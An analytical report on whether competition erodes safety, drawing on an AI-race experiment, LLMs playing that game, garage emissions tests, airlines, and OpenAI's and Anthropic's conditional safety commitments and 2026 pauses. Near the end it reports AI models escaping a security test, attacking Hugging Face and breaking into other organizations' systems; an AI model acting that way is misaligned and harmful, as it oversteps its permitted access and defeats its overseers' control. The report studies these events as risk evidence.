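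The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants in 172 pairs made from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe in 64 percent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and in 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent.

The data supported neither of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, or publicly recorded before collecting the data. They had expected people to play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and a person's choice in a separate gambling task to predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

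The researchers added the 10 percent version later because the first results had not matched their model. The gap between 64 and 56 percent is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions, which control for participants' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. Some of the gap may reflect differences in who took part. The three versions ran at different times over 13 months, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the group in the 10 percent version but 23 percent in the 60 percent version.

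### What the race does and does not establish

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in the races. The clearest was that players imitated their rivals. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70 percent. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

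The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, although the paper's title is based on it. Each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The effect is statistically significant in one of the four regressions that include position. In the two simplest, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

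Both patterns are exploratory, because the researchers decided to look for them after seeing the data, and anyone who tests enough patterns will find some that pass a statistical test by luck. The result on falling behind has a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. The evidence for imitation is stronger, but it also depends on the method. The researchers had preregistered a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. With that type, the estimated effect is less than half as large as in the matching regression, and its p-value is 0.057.

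The experiment also has no condition in which participants play alone, so it can't measure how much competition increases recklessness. Choosing Unsafe earns more in every round whatever the other player does, and someone playing alone might choose it just as often. A direct test would need some participants to develop the same technology without a rival, perhaps with a prize for reaching a fixed number of steps.

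Two other rules of the game limit the comparison with AI companies. First, a player who loses the race cannot suffer a setback, so someone who is behind risks very little by choosing Unsafe, whereas a real developer in second place could still cause a disaster. Second, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so the results don't measure how readily people would endanger the public to win.

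### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the experiment in August with AI models as the players. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people. The rate was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

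An average may not show what a player is responding to. In a reanalysis of the human data, the rival's last move best predicted a player's next choice, and the same was true of Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Adding more players did not consistently change how often the models chose Unsafe.

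The models may also have misunderstood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. That model was not one of the seven compared with people, so the test does not show whether those seven followed the game. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tried. The results are weak evidence about companies, because changing the prompt can reverse the effect of falling behind even when the incentives stay the same.

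### Experiments with and without a rival

Many experiments compare people who compete with people who do not, but their results conflict on whether competition harms moral behavior. In one influential experiment, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with different designs cast doubt on that result.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked research teams to design online experiments testing whether competition affects moral behavior. Each experiment had a competitive condition and a control condition. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organizers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. The organizers then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the 45 designs, about 400 to each.

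In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning £0.10 for each answer they claimed to have got right. In the competitive condition, they earned another £0.70 if they claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent. The team measured how much participants exaggerated their scores. In another design, participants did a tedious slider task and then chose how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In the competitive condition, the best of 25 participants at the slider task won £10.

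Across all 45 designs, competition made behavior slightly worse, by an average of 0.086 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144). If behavior follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect.

The effect varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in roughly three out of ten designs. Seven of the 45 designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition did harm, and two that it helped. A single experiment such as the AI race is therefore a poor guide to the general effect of competition,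 even if its result is sound.

The average depends somewhat on which designs are included. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect. In four designs, participants dropped out at different rates in the two conditions, and without those four, the estimate for the remaining 41 is smaller, at 0.066 standard deviations.

Eighteen of the designs measured giving, to charity or to other participants, and 23 measured cheating or deception. The kind of behavior measured explained little of the variation in results, but there were too few designs of each kind to rule out a difference.

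The project also helps compare spending on safety, which can slow a developer down, with sharing gains, which need not. Behaving well affected a participant's chance of winning in 26 designs but not in the other 19, which included the one with the charity donation. Huber and colleagues found no clear sign that this difference changed the effect of competition. If that result holds up, competing may make people slightly less generous even when generosity would not reduce their chance of winning. But the comparison has little statistical power, and strangers' online decisions about pennies are very different from a board's decisions about equity.

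### When customers want less safety

Competition can lower standards when customers benefit from the lower standard and other people bear the harm. In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract drivers and win their future repair work by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose car failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

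Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage and location. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each additional rival led facilities to pass a little over 1 percent of the cars they would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate continued to rise until a facility had about six rivals.

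The best evidence that the higher pass rate reflects cheating, and not cleaner cars in areas with more garages, comes from a change in the test rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing it from the car's computer, but the computer then lists some of its checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, while newer cars could have only one, which made cheating on them harder. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

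Competition also had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. At facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles and had no customers to lose, the estimates imply that pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points for each neighbor. Something other than competition may therefore lower pass rates in crowded areas, so these facilities are an imperfect comparison.

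New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. With no rivals nearby, new garages were stricter than established ones, and the estimates imply that they were more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five rivals. Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that new garages lead the race to the bottom therefore applies only in crowded markets.

The study infers cheating from pass rates rather than observing it directly. Garages also choose where to open, so the number of rivals is not random. Still, other explanations would have to account for the differences between old and new cars and between ordinary and luxury ones. The fixed price also matters, because garages that could compete on price would have less need to compete on leniency.

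Bennett and colleagues cite a similar finding about credit ratings, which rose after a third agency entered a market where companies pay for their own ratings. AI developers that hired their own safety auditors would have the same reason as car owners to choose lenient ones, so competition between auditors could weaken the audits.

### When customers cannot see safety

Airline passengers want to arrive alive, so their interests don't conflict with safety the way car owners' do. But they can't easily tell how well an airline maintains its planes. An airline that spends less on maintenance may not lose customers until something goes wrong, which may take years.

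*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined how rates of accidents and of less serious safety incidents at 35 large American airlines varied with profitability and other measures of financial health from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, especially among smaller airlines. This is consistent with the idea that companies short of money spend less on safety that customers can't see, but the correlation could have other explanations, such as bad management that harms both profits and safety.

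Her study is also about profits, not the number of rivals. More than two-thirds of the period it covers came before 1978, when the United States began to deregulate its airlines. Until then, the government controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes, so price competition is unlikely to explain most of the differences in profit.

A later study by Madsen, covering 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, found a more complicated pattern. According to a Brigham Young University news release, airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7 percent less likely.

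Madsen found that the risk of accidents was greatest at airlines close to their profit goals, where a small saving could decide whether they succeeded, rather than at those furthest below them. He doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach their goals. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because an airline can have low profits by industry standards and still be close to its own goal.

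### When good conduct attracts customers

Competition appears to have had the opposite effect on American manufacturers. Caroline Flammer's *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015) uses large cuts in import tariffs between 1992 and 2005, which exposed some domestic companies to more foreign competition. Flammer compared changes at these companies with those at companies in industries without such cuts. The exposed companies increased their corporate social responsibility, a broad term for voluntary efforts to help employees, communities and the environment.

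Flammer argues that companies used good conduct to stand out from their foreign rivals. Her use of tariff cuts is better suited to identifying a cause than a count of nearby garages, because no single company decides when tariffs fall. But companies have a reason to publicize their good works, and measures of social responsibility depend largely on what outsiders can observe. A company could therefore improve its reputation while spending less on precautions that outsiders wouldn't notice.

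In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small companies are not vulnerable to misconduct if each company responds to new competitors by serving a niche, or if the misconduct would provoke an emotional reaction. An AI developer could serve a niche by specializing in customers such as hospitals and banks, which lose a great deal when a model makes mistakes. It would then have a commercial reason to be more careful than its rivals, but mainly about the mistakes that matter to those customers.

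### Visible and hidden safety

These industries differ in whether customers can see a precaution. Visible safety means precautions that customers can check before they buy or learn about through use. With hidden safety, customers cannot tell whether a company has taken the precaution until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then. Visibility helps only if customers want the precaution. Car owners, for example, can tell which garages are strict, and they use that knowledge to avoid them.

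AI developers provide several kinds of safety at once, and competition probably affects each of them differently:

| Precaution | Can customers see it? | Do customers want it? | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a chatbot from giving false legal advice | Often, through use | Yes | More care |
| Protecting customers' private data from theft | Rarely, before a breach | Yes | Less care, unless outsiders check |
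| Refusing requests that might help hackers | Yes | Many do not | Less care |
| Testing whether a new model could escape human control | Rarely | Some do, but most of the benefit goes to others | Less care |

The first row describes the case in Tsoy's model of travel agencies. The third row is closest to the New York garages. If a developer refuses too many requests, it annoys legitimate users, who can switch to a more permissive model within minutes. But most victims of a cyberattack would have had no say in which model the attacker used.

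The table is an extrapolation from other industries, and its rows can change. A court judgment or a widely reported accident can make customers care about a precaution they had ignored. Published test results can make hidden safety visible, provided that buyers trust the tester. If the evaluator works for the developer and competes for its business, it has the same incentives as the New York garages.

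Customers see only some of a company's precautions, so its public safety record is no better than its total safety budget for judging how competition has affected the company.

### Thin profits or rivalry itself

If companies cut safety because they are short of money, investors or governments could help by giving them more. But if they cut it because they fear losing business to a rival, a rich company may cut safety too, and could spend the extra money on developing AI faster.

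The garage study suggests that rivalry, rather than a shortage of money, made garages more lenient. Test prices were uniform within the New York City area and within the rest of the state, so competition could not reduce what a garage earned from each test. It could still hurt profits by reducing the number of customers, but a garage that was simply short of money would have wanted to keep luxury-car owners as well. Instead, competition made garages more lenient mainly towards the owners who were likely to leave.

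The airline studies examine financial pressure but don't show how much of it came from competitors. The tariff cuts that Flammer studied increased competition directly, and corporate social responsibility rose. Cheaper imports usually also reduce domestic producers' profits, so neither competition nor lower profits necessarily makes a company less willing to spend on things that customers can see.

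The two explanations lead to different predictions for AI developers. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 19 times as large as Anthropic's. If thin profits lead companies to neglect safety, OpenAI should have been under much more pressure to do so. If fear of a close rival leads them to neglect it, the pressure on the two should have been similar, because their best models were almost level. A fair test would have to account for the difference between an AI company's losses and a struggling airline's. AI developers lose money largely because they choose to spend heavily on computing. As long as investors are willing to cover the losses, a developer can afford both the computing and the safety tests, but investors cannot give back the time the tests take.

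## Company safety promises that depend on what rivals do

Most frontier developers have published promises about what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Keeping such a promise can mean holding back a model while rivals carry on, so several companies have made their promises binding only if, or only as long as, rivals do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their promises over the years, and the reasons they gave are some evidence of how much competition influenced the changes.

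### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI warned that late-stage AGI development might become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

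OpenAI has promised to stop competing if a safety-conscious rival is ahead of it and close to AGI. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, such a promise is valuable because it comes from the follower. The leader cuts its own safety only to stop the follower from winning by taking fewer precautions. If the follower will drop out, a leader with no other close rival can take every precaution. The promise achieves much less when several developers are near the front, because the others keep racing after OpenAI stops. OpenAI would also have to conclude that its rival met all three conditions, and a company in a tight race has reasons to doubt each of them.

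OpenAI's 2023 essay on planning for AGI still presented the clause as part of a structure that gave OpenAI the right incentives. According to Euronews (2026), the company published new principles in April 2026 that left out the clause. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company considers the promise withdrawn.

Competition may be one reason for the change, since OpenAI is now free to continue even if another project is ahead. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a different reason for talking less about AGI. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. A promise to help one project build AGI first fits poorly with that aim.

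### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years, and did not make the promise conditional on what rivals did.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never provided that much and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. By then the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

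If the reports are right, OpenAI used the chips for work it valued more, and competition for customers probably made that work more valuable. However, a company with no rivals could also have preferred products to safety research. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20 percent of a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the same chips would be only 2 percent of it. OpenAI published no ongoing record of how much computing power the team used, so outsiders had to rely on leaks.

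### Rules that can loosen when a rival is careless

OpenAI's main rules for dangerous models are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets a High and a Critical threshold for several capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a committee of the board.

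The same version introduced a condition about rivals. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. Before doing so, it would have to:

- confirm that the risks in the world had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
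- keep its own safeguards more protective.

There is a sensible argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival lacks them, but it works only for misuse. If a rival has released an unguarded model that can help someone make a weapon, an attacker will use that model, so OpenAI's refusal to answer the same questions protects few people and annoys legitimate customers. But every careless developer adds to the risk that a model escapes human control. If two models each have an independent 10 percent chance of escaping, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one does.

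The requirement to stay more protective than rivals also limits how far standards can fall, at least among companies that follow it. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to just above a rival's level, that rival could not use OpenAI's move as a reason to relax further. But if a single developer had almost no safeguards, the requirement would allow all the others to drop to just above that level, as long as they judged that the overall risk had not grown.

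OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch thought the 2025 version was clearer than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because it generally doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

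Google DeepMind went further in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month had no such clause, but it defined dangerous capabilities as those that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A capability that a rival has already released is arguably no longer unique, so rivals' releases could also reduce Meta's duties.

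### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original as a promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company would have to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models.

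Anthropic's promise was always partly conditional. In a footnote to the 2024 version, the company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own models would then add little risk. But people outside the company, some of whom had discussed the policy with Anthropic's staff, understood it as a commitment to stop even if others did not.

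Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed the general duty to pause. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

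Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace. The developer that paused also loses its ability to do safety research and influence others, and the world could end up more dangerous than if it had not paused. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it changed the promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

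People disagree about whether a lone pause would be pointless or even harmful. In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone still makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely. But every developer in the model devotes the same share of its computing to safety, so the model cannot represent the effect of losing an unusually careful one. Anthropic's argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would replace it and remains so while racing them.

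### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The unconditional part includes keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It also requires regular Risk Reports on the dangers of Anthropic's models. The promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors and cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that double the rate of AI progress.

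| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have such a model, or soon will, have contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
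| Evidence that one is close and has weak or unknown precautions | No specific promise to delay |

The bottom row covers the case where neither of the other conditions holds. Anthropic does not list this case, but it is the most likely one. The leading developers were at most months apart in late 2026, and one careless or secretive competitor is enough to cancel a promise that depends on all of them. If Anthropic had three close competitors and was 90 percent sure that each was careful, independently of the others, the chance that all three were careful would be 73 percent. With five competitors, it would be 59 percent.

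The policy also says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, a point added in April 2026. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to copy any competitor's precaution that is clearly better than its own and that it could adopt at a similar cost, but it does not commit to a delay.

### Who has to go first

In the game from the beginning of the report, a developer that is careful while its rival cuts corners gets 1, but would get 2 by cutting corners too. If it promises to be careful only as long as its rival is, it can avoid being left with 1, and both can still be careful and get 3 each. A conditional promise can also make care possible when the board or investors would reject an unconditional one.

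Suppose two developers each promise to be careful if the other is. They keep their promises if both are careful, but they also keep them if both cut corners, and each can then truthfully say that it is waiting for the other.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises differ in what they require when evidence about rivals is incomplete. OpenAI's Preparedness clause keeps its safeguards in place until the company has confirmed that a rival released a dangerous system without them. Anthropic's clause about careful competitors creates a specific duty to delay only once the company has strong evidence about all of them.

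Better evidence would help, and Anthropic encourages developers to invest in demonstrations of safety that outsiders can follow. Its own first attempt under the new policy, the February 2026 Risk Report, shows how hard this is. METR (2026) reviewed the report's conclusion about AI research and development and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people using the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before automating all of it.

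A rival that read that review would have had good reason to hesitate before trusting Anthropic. But Anthropic's policy had invited the kind of outside criticism that makes trust possible later.

### Did rivals cause the changes?

Anthropic had already loosened its policy several times before 2026, usually with a technical explanation. The policy's change log records these revisions:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
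|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests after six months of accumulated improvements to a model, up from three | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| October 2024 | An early threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt triggers more tests, and no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | The capability, at the level first chosen, does not require those safeguards |
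| March 2025 | No more promise to write the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | The promise added unnecessary complexity |
| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Misuse by ordinary users is a greater danger than theft by the few employees capable of it |

None of these explanations mentions rivals, and some are convincing. Companies learned a lot about testing after 2023, and a rule that forces staff to repeat shallow tests every three months could make a model less safe.

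The timing of the last change invites suspicion, however, because Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out at the time that the company had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but it had not published the more detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised. Competition can bring a release date forward, and the date can put pressure on a company to relax its rules, but there is no direct evidence that this happened here.

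The February 2026 change is different because Anthropic itself blamed competition. Even then, competition was only part of its explanation. In a post about version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and a slower laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results.
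- Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

On the last point, Anthropic cited a security standard from RAND, an American research institute, that aims to stop the most capable spy agencies from stealing a model. RAND called meeting the standard "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community, so the first promise was partly unworkable. A company without rivals would face the same obstacle, but it could wait for a solution without losing its business, whereas others would overtake Anthropic while it waited.

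Anthropic's record before the change supports this mixed explanation. The company put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 despite strong competition, and later described their cost as reasonable. It replaced the promise before reaching the levels at which it expected safeguards to cost much more. It also had more revenue to lose by pausing than in 2023, when it had little, because its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 alone. An owner who had always been willing to pay a little for safety, but never a lot, would have acted the same way.

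Critics care more about how the change affects trust than about the reasons for it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter post, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's promises are worth anything. He adds that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, other companies have little reason to try. In an assurance game, that loss of trust could be harmful.

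### When rivals copied a promise

Competition also helped spread the first version of Anthropic's policy. Within a few months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later added bioweapons filters like Anthropic's. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". The British government was also asking AI companies for such policies before its safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

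Competition for staff may have helped responsible practices spread between companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tells recruits who chose the company because of a responsible practice to mention this to the employers they turned down. He claims that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who quotes Amodei's essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a recruit may name a practice just to fit in, and that Anthropic speeds up the race for capability while it sets its example. Practices are most likely to spread this way if recruits can see them and rivals can copy them at little cost.

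After removing the duty to pause, Anthropic kept working on its remaining, non-binding goals. One was to build an automated system that could find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for doing so. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic judged its own success, and it had chosen goals that it considered ambitious but achievable. Still, finishing early suggests that the company was not trying to do as little as possible.

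### What companies spend on safety

Promises would matter less if companies published what they spend on safety, but few useful figures exist. Anthropic has disclosed that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). This share excludes the computing power the company uses to serve customers. If research took half of all its computing power, safety would have received 3 percent of the total.

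The figure cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's 20 percent, which was a share of all the computing power it had secured by a certain date. The figure covers only one week, which is too short to show whether competition changes the share over time. Companies may also classify work differently, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

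Testing time is another possible measure of care. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Shorter testing is therefore weak evidence of less care unless the tests also miss more problems.

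Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing gives no total for safety spending. In the draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and says it must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. It also tells investors that new models increase customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that staying at the frontier requires releasing models continually. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long contracts and could leave. Delaying a release could therefore cost Anthropic revenue, although the company also says it believes the market will reward safe and trustworthy systems.

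A shortage of cash alone cannot explain the trade-off. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, points out that Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. The company also owed around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, most of which it could not cancel. It could easily pay for more safety researchers, but every month without a new model would put at risk the revenue it needs for those contracts.

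Mowshowitz thinks that the prospectus understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that rivals will beat it if it fails to do so. This would put Anthropic in a race to build the kind of highly capable model that it has conditionally promised to delay.

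### Risks that Anthropic shares with its rivals

The public version of Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length is weak evidence of how carefully they behave. Some of the risks concern competition. Anthropic warns that other AI companies may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave dangers that its own precautions cannot remove, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

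Anthropic also expects to suffer from other companies' mistakes. A serious incident with any frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to the passage quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want stricter rules for everyone, but it also weakens each company's reason to spend on its own safety, since its competitors would share the benefit.

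Accidents can also be expensive for the company that causes them. Anthropic warns that it may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. More testing before release could save money. But Anthropic also acknowledges that new models could develop so quickly that it cannot evaluate and safeguard them first, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

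### Staff who warn and staff who move

Employees sometimes know how a company treats safety before the public does. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, and wrote that AI companies were rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, agreed with him and estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years.

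Both men know the technology well, but the warnings Dagens PS reports are about danger and speed. They include no spending figures and no claim that Anthropic's safety budget had shrunk. They are better evidence that some insiders consider the whole race reckless than that competition has reduced any one company's safety efforts. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts shocked her, but that some of this might be marketing before the companies' stock-market listings.

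Almost three months after Coxon resigned, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for the conditions in its policy. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, until January 2027, and had paused the general release of new advanced models. He called the delays costly and attributed them to precaution, not a particular incident, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. The planned moves alone would involve about 2 percent of the roughly 5,300 people who worked there in September.

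The six-week delay was close to the typical time a model had stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index, so it was a commercial risk. It came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had just raised a record sum and had more money to spare than ever. Anthropic chose to delay even though it had given up its general promise to pause nine months earlier, on the grounds that rivals might not stop.

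## The attempt to slow AI development together in 2026

Anthropic's November delay followed six months of debate among the leading American developers about slowing down together. In June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). The same month, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make the rules and that no single company should decide how fast AI advances (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By December, each company had held back some of its own work without waiting for the other, but they had not agreed on a common limit.

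### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into other organizations' systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an earlier problem, in which staff stopped using a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. They restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

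On August 18, OpenAI announced a larger pause. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted that run on August 28.

OpenAI had also stopped using its frontier models for research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, and assessed each task before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The strictest rules applied to Astra, an unreleased model that the company thought might be capable of serious cyberattacks. Much of the work on Astra was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause.

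According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said only that it had "incurred great cost", while its work on customer products continued. Outside experts estimated that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. The higher figure is 0.15 percent of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, but the estimate excludes the cost of the delay and the engineers' time. The new monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it covers. This increase is lasting, but it is much less than 20 percent of OpenAI's total computing.

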